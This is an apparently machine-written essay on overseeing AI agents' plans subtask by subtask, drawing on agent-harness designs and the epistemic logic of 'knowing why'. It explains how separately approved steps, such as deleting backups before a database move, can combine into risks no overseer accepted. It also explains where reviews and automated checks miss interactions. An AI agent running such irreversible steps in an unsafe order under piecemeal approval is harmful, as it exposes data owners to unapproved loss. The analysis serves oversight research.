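# Overseeing an AI agent's plan in pieces, and whether reasons for the parts explain the whole

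## What it means to check a plan piece by piece

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many actions, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a cloud provider's controls, and sometimes other models. Given a long task, an agent usually starts by making a plan that sets out the subtasks, their order and how they depend on one another. A subtask is a part of the plan that someone can describe, carry out and check separately from the rest. The overseer is the person or model that approves, corrects or rejects what the agent does. In decomposed oversight, overseers judge the subtasks separately.

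When every subtask in a plan has a good reason behind it, the plan often has one too, and people using decomposed oversight may infer that it does. But the plan can still fail, do damage, or succeed without anyone being able to say why. Logicians who study what it takes to know why something is so have a parallel result, that a person can know why A is true and why B is true without knowing why the conjunction "A and B" is true.

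### How a present-day agent splits its work

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly typical design in *OneDayAgent*. Their system is a harness, the software around a language model that feeds it instructions, runs its tools and stores its results. The harness takes an everyday request, such as collecting evidence from the web and turning it into a slide deck. It then has the model write an ordered list of subtasks (at most six in their experiments). Within each subtask, the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it can submit a short answer with any files it has made. Later subtasks receive those answers and files, but not the full record of the steps behind them. A synthesis step then merges the results into one product, and a verification step compares that product with the original request and sends any defects back for repair.

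Zheng and colleagues added that last check because completing every subtask "does not guarantee that the deliverable satisfies the original request". The agent may lose track of an early constraint, or produce a file that looks fine on its own but leaves out something the user asked for. On a benchmark of 104 everyday tasks, the same model scored 0.771 out of 1 with neither splitting nor the final check, 0.804 with either one alone, and 0.821 with both. The differences are modest, but checking the whole at the end helped about as much as splitting the work.

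Many agents also hand subtasks to subagents, which are additional model instances that each work on one piece. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for how well models delegate, describes the pattern that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor share. A main agent breaks up the task and starts subagents in waves, several at a time. Each subagent has its own instructions, a short list of permitted tools, and its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once). When it finishes, it returns a concise summary to the main agent.

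Each subtask is deliberately given a fresh context to guard against problems that arise in long ones. *A harness for every task* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the longer Anthropic's model Claude works on a complex task in one context window, the more likely it is to stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. Claude also drifts from the original objective as the software condenses earlier turns to save room, which can lose details such as "don't do X" instructions. However, a subagent working on one piece in a fresh context may have no information about the others.

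Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes runs in which Claude writes a script that starts tens to hundreds of subagents, sets other agents to refute their findings, and combines the results into a single answer. Its main example is a port of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port came to roughly 750,000 lines and took eleven days from first commit to merge. Two reviewers checked each file individually, while the build and the existing test suite exercised the files together. A repair loop ran until both came out clean. OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation describes a similar process in Codex, which waits for all the requested results and then returns one consolidated response. Users originally had to ask for subagents explicitly, but at the Ultra setting OpenAI now lets ChatGPT delegate suitable work without being asked.

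Splitting does not suit every task. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, draw a finished task as a graph of steps, with an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would have gone markedly worse without it. Where a single arrow is all that joins two regions of the graph, the task comes apart cleanly. Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they tried several ways of dividing work:

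| Benchmark | Single agent | Three existing splitting methods | Yuan and colleagues' method, which splits only at predicted joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks (AgentIF-OneDay) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that on the command-line tasks, splitting broke up chains of steps that depended on each other. They acknowledge that the graph is complete only when the work is over. An agent that divides a task beforehand therefore has to guess where the natural divisions are.

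Experiments with larger groups support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of agents building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Agents running on older models edited the same files, proposed changes that often conflicted, and then abandoned them. Agents running on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. This avoided conflicts but doesn't show that the agents could manage a real dependency between their pieces. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 shared files substantially and also had a high rate of accepted changes.

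### Why overseers end up judging pieces

The most obvious reason to check a plan piece by piece is its length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. In May 2026 it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An overseer who followed a 16-hour task at close to a human expert's pace would spend about two working days on a single run. Some runs take far longer to finish. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, discusses agents whose tasks take days or weeks, including how the world changes while an agent waits. A reason given for one part of a plan may no longer hold a few days later.

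METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. So the tasks that are long in METR's sense, and hardest to review in one sitting, are also the least likely to have parts that can be reviewed separately.

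The speed of AI output adds to the pressure on reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. The unit of review was the pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague can check before it goes in. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard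 to maintain.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review capacity does not scale, so review under time pressure becomes a formality. It proposes that an independent agent do the reviewing and that people intervene only when the agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. This would relieve the shortage of reviewers but would not, by itself, change the unit of review. Whether the reviewer is a person or a model, looking at one change at a time can miss how two changes interact.

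Reviewers' expertise also limits what they can check. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the best-performing subagents among the practical variants were specialists, including an academic literature researcher, a financial market analyst and a builder of office reports. Few people could check all of their output equally well. An example in OpenAI's documentation divides the review of a change among specialist agents, with one checking security, another looking for bugs, another assessing maintainability, and so on. Each specialist can vouch for one aspect, but no one is responsible for vouching for the combination unless someone creates that job.

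Coding tools reinforce the habit of checking a plan piece by piece. A Codex user may get an approval request from one subagent's thread while looking at another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that, for most individual and team users, an automated check now examines each tool call by default and blocks those it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In both cases, the user or the automated check normally decides on an action, with the plan at most as background.

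### A reason to believe and a reason why

Anyone who approves a subtask has, or should have, a justification for approving it. A justification is a reason to believe that a claim is true or a step is acceptable, whereas an explanation is an account of why something is so. People often use "reason" for both, and much of the difficulty in checking a plan piece by piece comes from confusing the two.

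The standard illustration is a flagpole. Suppose the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon and a vertical pole casts a shadow ten metres long on level ground. The height *h*, the shadow's length *s* and the sun's angle θ satisfy

*h* = *s* × tan θ,

and since the tangent of 45 degrees is 1, the pole is ten metres tall. The shadow is an excellent justification for believing this. It does not explain it. The pole is ten metres tall because somebody made it that tall, and it will still be ten metres tall at midnight, when there is no shadow. In the other direction the equation does serve an explanation: the shadow is ten metres long because the pole is ten metres tall and the sun is where it is.

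*Two Flagpoles are More Paradoxical than One* credits the case to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. It challenged the view that explaining a fact means deriving it from laws of nature and particular facts. If the flagpole's height and its shadow's length are swapped in the derivation, the argument may still be valid, but it is no longer an explanation.

Xu, Wang and Studer (2016), in *A Logic of Knowing Why*, use the flagpole to illustrate the general difference between justification and explanation. A justification gives a reason for believing a claim, but the claim may still be false, for example if the ground slopes or someone misread the angle. An explanation gives a reason why the claim is true, so it presupposes that the claim is true, and no one can explain why the pole is ten metres tall if it is nine.

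Overseers rely mostly on justifications. Passing tests are a reason to believe that a piece of code works, and a clean record is a reason to trust the agent that wrote it, but neither makes the code work. These justifications may be enough for deciding whether to approve one change. They are less useful for predicting how that change will interact with another, because the overseer then needs to know what the code depends on to work.

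### The storage bill

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage bill, and the agent plans two subtasks. Subtask A deletes the old backups, which the agent justifies by saying that the main database is intact. Subtask B moves the main database to a cheaper host, which the agent justifies by saying that backups exist if the move fails. An overseer who inspects the system before work begins finds that the database is intact and the backups exist, so each subtask deserves approval when judged on its own.

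If the agent does A first, the backups that justified B are gone. If the move then fails and corrupts the database, the company has no copy to restore. Both facts given to the overseer were true at the time of approval, but subtask A made false a condition that B's justification relied on. This is known as interference.

The opposite order works if someone confirms that the whole database has arrived before the agent deletes the old copies. When the agent does B first, the backups are still in place during the move. If the move fails, the company restores the database from them and postpones A. Running A and B at the same time on two subagents doesn't give this protection, because the deletion may finish before the move does.

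The existence of backups is a large part of what makes the move acceptable, not just evidence that it is, and the same is true of the intact database and the deletion. Each ground therefore partly explains why its own subtask is acceptable in the starting state. The two grounds still do not make A followed by B acceptable, so the problem here is not weak evidence.

The overseer lacks support for the combination claim, which is that the subtasks, carried out together, achieve the task without unwanted effects. Any reason for that claim has to mention both subtasks and their order. Such a reason could go missing if different subagents handle the deletion and the move. The first needs to find out whether the database is intact, and the second needs to find out whether backups exist. If each briefly reports that its precondition holds, the main agent receives two true reports and no warning.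 A check at the end, like the one Zheng and colleagues use, would not help much, because an agent cannot restore a deleted backup the way it can repair a slide deck.

Approving the parts of a plan leaves three separate questions open:

1. Do the parts achieve the goal together?
2. Is the combination safe?
3. Does anyone know why these parts belong together?

Every subtask's estimate can be correct even though the whole plan misses its target. Suppose the old host adds a surcharge to any account that holds more than ten terabytes, and the database and the backups take up six terabytes each. Either deleting the backups or moving the database would bring the account under the limit, so each subtask's estimate correctly counts the surcharge among its savings. But the company can save the surcharge only once. If the plan needs the sum of the two estimates to reach its target, it will fall short,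 even if the agent does everything in a safe order.

A plan can also reach its goal and still be unsafe. If the agent deletes the backups before moving the data, the move may well succeed, with a lower bill and no data lost. But the company has run a risk that no overseer knowingly accepted, and nobody would notice it from the result alone.

A good and safe outcome also doesn't show that anyone knows why the parts belong together. Imagine that the agent's software starts with whichever job will take longest and waits for each job to succeed before starting the next. This month the move takes longest, so it finishes before the backups are deleted. The bill comes down, the data are never at risk, and neither the engineers nor the overseer could say that the order made any difference. A few months later the company runs the same plan on a smaller database, where the move takes less time than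 the deletion, so the software deletes the backups before the move starts.

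## The logic of knowing why and its treatment of conjunction

When the storage plan happens to run in a safe order, the engineers know that the bill fell and that no data were at risk, but they do not know why the plan was safe. Xu and colleagues built a logic that can express this difference. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, has long had a symbol K for "knows that". They added a symbol Ky for "knows why" and worked out which inferences it supports. It does not support the conjunction principle, the principle that someone who knows why A and knows why B also knows why A-and-B.

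### Knowing that there is an explanation, and knowing which

The logic starts from an analysis of questions by Jaakko Hintikka, whose work in the 1960s founded epistemic logic. Hintikka treated a question as a request for knowledge. A question has a presupposition, which is what the asker already knows, and a desideratum, which is what the asker wants to come to know. For "Who murdered Mary?", writing M(x, Mary) for "x murdered Mary", they are:

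- presupposition: K∃x M(x, Mary)
- desideratum: ∃x K M(x, Mary)

The two formulas differ only in the order of K and ∃x ("there is an x such that"). When K comes first, the asker knows that somebody murdered Mary, as a detective does at the start of a case. When ∃x comes first, there is a particular person whom the asker knows to be the murderer, which is the knowledge the detective hopes to end with.

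Hintikka also required that an answer be conclusive. In *Beyond knowing that*, Wang (2016) explains that someone who asks who gave the first speech learns little from the answer "the first speaker". The answer is true, but it is conclusive only if the asker also knows who the first speaker is.

Why-questions did not get the same treatment. Hintikka regarded them as a degenerate case in which the presupposition and the desideratum coincide: both are just K φ, where φ (phi) stands for whatever fact is in question. Xu and colleagues instead follow two later authors, Koura and Schurz, in letting x range over explanations. If E(x, φ) means "x explains φ", a why-question has the same two parts as a who-question:

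- presupposition: K∃x E(x, φ), knowing that φ has some explanation
- desideratum: ∃x K E(x, φ), knowing of one explanation that it explains φ

Someone knows why something is true only if there is a particular explanation that they know to be the right one. Suppose an engineer reads in a log that the database move finished before the deletion of the backups began. The engineer knows that the agent's software either runs each job after the jobs it depends on or starts with the job that will take longest. Both rules would account for the order in the log, so the engineer knows that the order has an explanation. But the engineer doesn't know which explanation is right, and the two rules will give different results on a smaller database.

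### What a model contains

The language of the logic has basic statements such as p and q, the connectives "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), and the two knowledge symbols. An optional subscript on a knowledge symbol shows whose knowledge it is. An implication φ → ψ is shorthand for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ), so it is a negation, which will matter for the countermodel below.

Ky is a single symbol with the meaning of ∃xK built in. The language has no separate "there is" and no names for explanations. Wang recommends combining the quantifier and K in this way because full epistemic logics with quantifiers are often undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every formula whether it is valid. The smaller language can still express that someone knows Fermat's last theorem is true without knowing why (K p ∧ ¬Ky p), and that they know somebody else, such as Andrew Wiles, knows why.

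To give these formulas a meaning, Xu and colleagues define a model with the following parts:

- **Worlds.** A world is a complete way things might be. For each agent, the model links a world to all the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart from it. Every world has a link to itself, links run in both directions, and if one world links to a second and that one to a third, the first also links to the third.
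- **A valuation**, which fixes the basic statements that are true at each world.
- **Explanations.** The same stock of explanations is available at every world. It is closed under application, so that for any explanations s and t it also contains a combined explanation s·t. It always contains a special member *e*, the self-evident explanation.
- **An admissible explanation function**, written 𝓔. For an explanation t and a formula φ, 𝓔(t, φ) is the set of worlds at which t explains φ.

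The logic also has a self-evident set Λ (lambda), a set of tautologies that every agent can explain. A tautology is a formula that is true purely because of how "not", "and" and the other connectives work. Whoever uses the logic chooses Λ. The example that Xu and colleagues give contains every formula of the forms φ ∧ ψ → φ and φ ∧ ψ → ψ, in which a conjunction implies one of its parts.

The explanation function has to meet two conditions:

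1. At any world where s explains φ → ψ and t explains φ, s·t explains ψ. In symbols, 𝓔(s, φ → ψ) ∩ 𝓔(t, φ) ⊆ 𝓔(s·t, ψ).
2. If φ is in Λ, then *e* explains φ at every world.

Xu and colleagues wanted to capture only how explanations combine, and they left open what an explanation is. It could be a cause (the window broke because a stone hit it), a law of nature, a motive or a biological function. They borrowed the formal tools for combining explanations from justification logic, a logic for reasoning about explicit grounds for belief.

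The truth condition for K is the usual one: K φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world linked to it. Ky φ is true at a world if two things hold:

1. φ is true at every linked world.
2. There is one explanation t that explains φ at every linked world.

The word "one" expresses Hintikka's distinction. The scheduling example has two linked worlds. The dependency rule explains the order at one world, and the longest-first rule explains it at the other. No single explanation covers both, so K φ holds for the engineer but Ky φ does not.

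If the engineer opens the configuration file and finds the dependency rule, the longest-first world is ruled out. A single explanation now covers every remaining world, so the engineer knows why. *Dynamic Extensions for the Logic of Knowing Why with Public Announcements* (Pischke, 2017) treats such updates in general. Announcing a statement removes the worlds where it is false and leaves the set of explanations unchanged. Someone who knows that there is some explanation can therefore come to know which one it is by learning new facts, but learning them cannot add an explanation that was missing.

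Standard justification logic has another way of combining grounds, written s + t, which supports a claim wherever s or t does. Xu and colleagues deliberately left it out. With it, "the dependency rule or the longest-first rule" would count as a single explanation, and the engineer would know why without opening any file. In a finite model, anyone would then know why φ whenever every world had some explanation for it, even if the explanations differed. Xu and colleagues object that an explanation should be precise, and that nobody explains a theorem by saying that one of all the possible proofs up to a certain length works.

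### The axioms

The axioms for K are standard. Agents know the consequences of what they know, whatever they know is true, and they know what they know and what they don't. The axioms and rule that involve Ky are:

| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DISTY | Ky(φ → ψ) → (Ky φ → Ky ψ) | Someone who knows why φ implies ψ, and knows why φ, also knows why ψ. |
| PRES | Ky φ → K φ | Someone who knows why φ knows that φ. |
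| 4YK | Ky φ → K Ky φ | Someone who knows why φ knows that they know why. |
| NECKY | from φ ∈ Λ, infer Ky φ | Everyone knows why each member of the self-evident set is true. |

DISTY follows from the first condition on 𝓔. If at every linked world s explains φ → ψ and t explains φ, then s·t explains ψ at all of them. PRES repeats the first clause of the truth condition. 4YK holds because linked worlds share all their links, so an explanation that holds at every world linked to one of them also holds at every world linked to the others. NECKY follows from the second condition, with *e* as the explanation.

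NECKY is much weaker than the corresponding rule for K, under which an agent knows every theorem of the logic. Xu and colleagues restricted NECKY because a person can accept that something is a tautology without knowing why it is one. DISTY may not suit every kind of explanation, and they raise doubts about it themselves.

They prove that the system is sound and complete, meaning that the formulas derivable in it are exactly those true at every world of every model. So if a formula is false in even one model, it cannot be derived.

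One theorem of the logic is that if an agent does not know why φ, then it knows that it does not know why (¬Ky φ → K ¬Ky φ). But a human overseer who has read two convincing reports may well believe that they understand the whole plan when they don't. The logic rules out this mistake, so in this respect it describes a better overseer than most real ones and should be applied with some caution.

### Why the conjunction principle fails

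In symbols, the conjunction principle is

Ky φ ∧ Ky ψ → Ky(φ ∧ ψ).

Xu and colleagues point out that knowing why each of two claims is true does not entail knowing why both are true together. In their example from physics, quantum mechanics explains what happens at very small scales and general relativity explains what happens at very large ones. A physicist can have both explanations and still lack an explanation of why the two sets of facts occur together, because putting the two theories side by side does not produce a theory of everything.

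The example makes the failure plausible, but physics is complicated and someone could argue about what the physicist really knows. A model with a single world is enough to prove the point. Let p and q both be true at that world, *w*. Let Λ contain the formulas of the forms φ ∧ ψ → φ and φ ∧ ψ → ψ, and nothing else. Take two explanations, a and b, along with *e* and everything that application builds from these three. At *w*:

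- a explains p and nothing else;
- b explains q and nothing else;
- *e* explains the members of Λ and nothing else;
- combined explanations, such as a·b or *e*·a, explain nothing.

This meets all the requirements on a model:

| Requirement | How the model meets it |
|---|---|
| At least one world | There is *w*. |
| Links run both ways, carry over, and join each world to itself | The only link is from *w* to *w*. |
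| The explanations are closed under application and include *e* | The stock contains a, b, *e* and every combination of them. |
| Condition 1 on 𝓔 | It never comes into play, for the reason given below. |
| Condition 2 on 𝓔 | *e* explains every member of Λ at *w*, which is the only world. |

Only condition 1 could fail, because it can require a combined explanation to explain something. It applies only if some s explains an implication φ → ψ and some t explains its antecedent φ. Neither a nor b explains an implication, and the combined explanations explain nothing, so s would have to be *e* and the implication would have to belong to Λ. Every implication in Λ has a conjunction as its antecedent, so t would have to explain a conjunction. But a and b explain only p and q, and *e* explains only implications, which abbreviate negations. Nothing in the model explains a conjunction, so condition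 1 never applies.

By the truth condition, the agent knows why p at *w*, because p is true and a explains it at every linked world. The agent likewise knows why q, with b as the explanation. But the agent does not know why p ∧ q, because nothing explains p ∧ q. The principle is therefore false at *w*, so it is not derivable from the axioms with this choice of Λ.

Two stronger requirements would make no difference. One is that explanations should explain only truths, which the model already satisfies because p, q and the tautologies in Λ are all true. The other comes from an extended system for agents who can always explain their own knowledge and ignorance. The model can satisfy it with an added explanation that covers every true statement of the forms K φ, ¬K φ, Ky φ and ¬Ky φ. None of these is a conjunction or an implication, so condition 1 still does not apply and p ∧ q stays unexplained.

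The engineer with the log lacked a fact, which the configuration file supplied. The agent in the one-world model already knows every fact, including p ∧ q, so no announcement could help. It lacks an explanation of p ∧ q. Both problems can arise when someone checks a plan in pieces. Sometimes a reason for the combination exists but the overseer can't tell which of several it is, and sometimes nobody has a reason for the combination at all. Asking for more information helps only in the first case.

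The countermodel shows only that the axioms do not guarantee an explanation of a conjunction, however trivial the conjunction is. Nothing in it explains p ∧ p, for the same reason that nothing explains p ∧ q, so the agent knows why p without knowing why p ∧ p. It is hard to imagine a person in that position. The model does not show that explanations of conjunctions are often missing in practice, or which ones are missing.

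In the other direction, someone who knows why a conjunction holds also knows why each part holds. Since φ ∧ ψ → φ is in Λ, NECKY and DISTY give Ky(φ ∧ ψ) → Ky φ, and the same holds for ψ. The definition also allows an empty Λ, in which case this direction would fail too.

### Restoring the principle with one tautology

The failure depends on what Λ leaves out. Consider the tautology

φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)),

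which allows one to put two truths together into a conjunction. Once every formula of this form is in Λ, the conjunction principle follows in a few steps:

1. Ky(φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ))), by NECKY.
2. Ky φ → Ky(ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)), from step 1 by DISTY.
3. Ky(ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) → (Ky ψ → Ky(φ ∧ ψ)), by DISTY again.
4. Ky φ → (Ky ψ → Ky(φ ∧ ψ)), from steps 2 and 3.
5. Ky φ ∧ Ky ψ → Ky(φ ∧ ψ), which is step 4 rearranged.

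The same steps repair the one-world model. If *e* has to explain p → (q → (p ∧ q)), then by condition 1, *e*·a explains q → (p ∧ q) and (*e*·a)·b explains p ∧ q. This new explanation combines the reason for p, the reason for q, and the observation that two truths make a true conjunction.

Whether to add the tautology therefore depends on whether such a bundle counts as an explanation. The bundle answers "why p and q?" if the question is a request for a list, but not if it means "why are p and q true together?" Xu and colleagues have the second reading in mind when they describe the missing item as an explanation of the co-occurrence of the two facts. Their sample Λ fits that reading, since it includes the tautologies for splitting a conjunction but not the one for forming it. Wei's *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) keeps the same sample Λ in a newer logic that adds degrees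 of understanding.

A bundle of reasons to believe two claims is normally good enough as a reason to believe their conjunction. Justification logic's counterpart of Λ, called a constant specification, can cover all the axioms of the logic. If these include the pairing tautology, the derivation above also works for justifications, and someone with conclusive grounds for φ and for ψ has a conclusive ground for φ ∧ ψ. An overseer can therefore combine reasons to believe that two subtasks went well into a reason to believe that both did, even where the reasons why they went well do not combine this way.

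Xu and colleagues allow only tautologies in Λ, because adding all the logic's axioms to avoid the problem would have a false consequence. K φ → φ is an axiom, since whatever someone knows is true. If it were in Λ, one use of DISTY would give Ky K φ → Ky φ. Anyone who knew why they knew that the window was broken would then know why the window was broken. But a person who saw the broken glass may know why they know the window was broken without knowing why it was broken.

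### Ordinary knowledge and knowing how

K satisfies the conjunction principle in every model. If p and q are both true at every world the agent cannot rule out, then p ∧ q is also true at all of those worlds. The derivation has the same form as the one for Ky, except that agents know every theorem, so the pairing tautology is available without a separate decision to include it. Liu, Wang and Ding (2018), in *Weakly Aggregative Modal Logic*, note that the principle is a theorem of even the weakest normal modal logic. Normal modal logics are those in which an operator means "true at every linked world".

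They also describe operators for which it fails. Suppose that at a dinner party for married couples, at least one person in each couple is a logician and at least one is Chinese. It does not follow that every couple includes a Chinese logician, since the logician and the Chinese guest may be different people. Each claim here requires a person with the property, just as each Ky claim requires an explanation, and the person or explanation may be different for each claim.

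Ky is weaker still. If each couple also includes someone who likes spicy food, then one person in each couple must have at least two of the three properties, because only two people share them. But someone can know why p, why q and why r without knowing why at least two of them are true together, because the axioms don't guarantee an explanation of that claim either.

The principle fails for knowing how in yet another way. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who knows how to prove a deep theorem and how to get drunk, but doesn't know how to prove the theorem while drunk. It may be impossible to do both at once. With knowing why, both facts are already true, so their conjunction is true as well, and only its explanation can be missing. The failure of the conjunction principle therefore bears on whether anyone knows why a plan's parts belong together, and is not evidence that the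 plan is unsafe or will miss its goal.

### From one conjunction to a plan

Xu and colleagues did not write their logic about AI agents, and nobody seems to have applied Ky to overseeing an agent's plan. Wei mentions large language models only as a reason to care about understanding. The closest work, *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023), uses a related kind of model but studies how one agent should choose an explanation that another can follow, and it rules out any explanation containing something the listener cannot justify. Xu and colleagues are therefore not responsible for any faults in the application to plans that follows.

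Say a plan has n subtasks, and let φ₁, …, φₙ be statements about them. Somebody has to decide what these statements are. Because of PRES, nobody can know why φ₁ unless φ₁ is true, so a forecast that turns out wrong will not do. That still leaves several candidates:

| What φᵢ states | In the storage plan | What the conjunction leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask i is acceptable in the starting state. | The move is acceptable while the backups exist. | How one subtask changes the state in which another begins |
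| The agent has completed subtask i. | The database is on the cheaper host. | The order of the subtasks, and risks along the way |
| The agent has completed subtask i, and its precondition held throughout. | The database is on the cheaper host, and the backups existed during the whole move. | Whether the results add up to the goal |

This is a modelling choice, and the logic gives no grounds for preferring one row over another. A more detailed φᵢ puts more of the overseer's work into the subtask reviews, while a less detailed one leaves more to explain about the combination. The order of the subtasks is especially easy to lose, because "The agent deleted the backups and moved the database" is the same conjunction whichever job came first. For the order to count, one of the statements has to specify it.

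Suppose the overseer knows why each of φ₁, …, φₙ is true. By PRES, the overseer knows that each is true, and since K satisfies the conjunction principle, the overseer also knows that φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ is true, but may not know why. If the pairing tautology is in Λ, the conjunction principle also holds for knowing why, and applying it n − 1 times shows that the overseer knows why the whole conjunction is true. Without that tautology, the overseer may not know why the conjunction is true even when there are only two subtasks.

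Reviewing subtasks in pairs does not solve this problem. With Λ as in the countermodel, an overseer may know why p ∧ q, why p ∧ r and why q ∧ r without knowing why p ∧ q ∧ r. The tautologies in Λ only allow explanations of the pairs to yield explanations of p, q and r individually, not of all three together. A reviewer who understands every two-way interaction in a plan may therefore still be unable to explain how three subtasks fit together.

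The problem is worse when different subagents hold the explanations. Suppose subagent 1 knows why φ₁, subagent 2 knows why φ₂, and their short summaries let the main agent m know this, so Kₘ Ky₁ φ₁ and Kₘ Ky₂ φ₂ are both true. The main agent can then work out that φ₁ and φ₂ are true, just as someone who trusts Wiles can know that Fermat's last theorem is true. But it may not know why either is true. If it doesn't, the pairing tautology doesn't help, because DISTY combines explanations that one agent has, and the main agent has none. The subagents would need to pass on their explanations, or enough information for the main agent to work them out.

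### The link to the goal

Even an overseer who knows why φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ is true may not know why the plan met its goal. Let G be the statement that the agent achieved the task without unwanted effects. To reach Ky G by DISTY, the overseer needs two premises:

- Ky(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ), knowing why all the subtask statements are true;
- Ky(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ → G), knowing why their all being true means that the goal is met.

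The implication in the second premise, φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ → G, is the closest thing in the logic to the combination claim, and knowing that it is true is not enough. An implication in this logic is true whenever its consequent is, so an overseer who knows that the goal was met automatically knows that the implication is true (K), but may not know why it is true (Ky).

Adding tautologies to Λ cannot supply this premise either. A model with a single world shows why. In that world p, q and G are all true, a explains p, b explains q, and Λ contains every tautology. The conjunction principle then holds, and the agent can explain everything that follows logically from p and q. But G does not follow from them, so it can be left unexplained. In that case the agent knows why p ∧ q and knows that p ∧ q → G, but does not know why G. The case for the missing link is therefore stronger than the case against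 the conjunction principle, because the latter fails once one accepts the pairing tautology.

An overseer who knows why φ₁ → (φ₂ → G) is true can reach the goal without explaining the conjunction, since with Ky φ₁ and Ky φ₂, two uses of DISTY give Ky G. This implication is logically equivalent to φ₁ ∧ φ₂ → G, but someone who knows why φ₁, why φ₂ and why φ₁ ∧ φ₂ → G may still lack Ky G if Λ is small, because they have no explanation of φ₁ ∧ φ₂ to use with DISTY. An actual overseer who understood one form of the implication would presumably understand the other, so this difference has more to do with the logic than with oversight. In either form, though, the implication relates both subtasks to the goal, and separate reasons for φ₁ and φ₂ do not explain it.

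In the storage plan, let φ₁ be "the agent has deleted the old backups" and φ₂ be "the agent has moved the whole database to the cheaper host". Let G be "the bill is lower, and the company could have restored its data at any point during the move". An overseer who has not seen the order of the jobs cannot rule out a world where the deletion came first and the move happened to succeed. In that world, φ₁ and φ₂ are true and G is false. So the overseer does not know that φ₁ ∧ φ₂ → G, let alone why.

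Suppose the overseer then finds φ₃ in the log, "the agent confirmed the move before it began the deletion". The link from φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ to G now has a short explanation: the backups existed for as long as the company might have needed them, and afterwards the company paid a lower rate to store less. But φ₃ concerns the order of the two subtasks, so a reviewer assigned to only one of them would have no particular reason to report it. To know why G by this route, the overseer must also know why φ₃ is true. If it is true because the software starts with whichever job takes longest, an overseer who learns this can also see that the order could reverse on a smaller database.

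## Whether the result survives other accounts of knowing why

The countermodel to the conjunction principle works only because Λ leaves out one tautology, φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)). A critic can object that this tautology is as self-evident as the ones Xu and colleagues put in their sample Λ. Anyone who sees that "A and B" implies A can surely also see that A and B together imply "A and B". On this view, the principle's failure comes from an odd choice of Λ and has little to do with explanation.

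### Whether a list of explanations is an explanation

Justification logic makes the critic's proposal exact, because its formulas include the grounds for a claim. The formula t:φ means that t is a justification for φ, and a constant such as c stands for an unanalysed ground. Suppose t:φ and s:ψ are true, and c is the ground for the pairing tautology. Applying c to t and the result to s, as in the repaired countermodel, gives ((c·t)·s):(φ ∧ ψ).

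Luo, Studer and Dastani state the general rule behind this in *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*. If B is derivable from A₁, …, Aₙ, then grounds x₁, …, xₙ for the premises combine into a ground t·x₁·…·xₙ for B, as long as the constants cover the logic's axioms. The rule covers conjunctions of any length as a special case.

Luo and colleagues drop this guarantee in their own model to represent listeners with limited reasoning power. In that model, a listener may have grounds for F → G and for F but none for G. The listener has to justify every deduction step in an explanation as well as every premise. Where the listener can't, the model puts a variable, which marks an open assumption, and the listener understands the explanation only if the finished term contains no variables. A listener with grounds for φ and ψ but none for the pairing step ends up with a variable where (c·t)·s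 should be. The conjunction principle can therefore fail here too, but only for someone who can't follow one of the simplest inferences. Few overseers are like that, so the model gives the critic some support.

Xu and colleagues object to the sum operator s + t because many candidate explanations are not one explanation. This objection doesn't help against the critic either, because (c·t)·s keeps and uses both grounds.

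Adding sums of explanations would not restore the conjunction principle. If a explains p and b explains q, then a + b explains p and q separately. But a sum explains only what one of its members explains, so p ∧ q still has no explanation when sums are added to the one-world countermodel. In this logic, even a single explanation of each of two facts need not explain their conjunction.

A better reply to the critic is to accept the tautology and examine what "why" means. Xu and colleagues point out that "I know why Frank went to Beijing on Monday" has several readings. The speaker may know why Frank went and Mary did not, why he went to Beijing and not Shanghai, or why he went on Monday and not Tuesday. One way to represent such a contrast, which they take from Koura, is as a conjunction inside the formula, Ky(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

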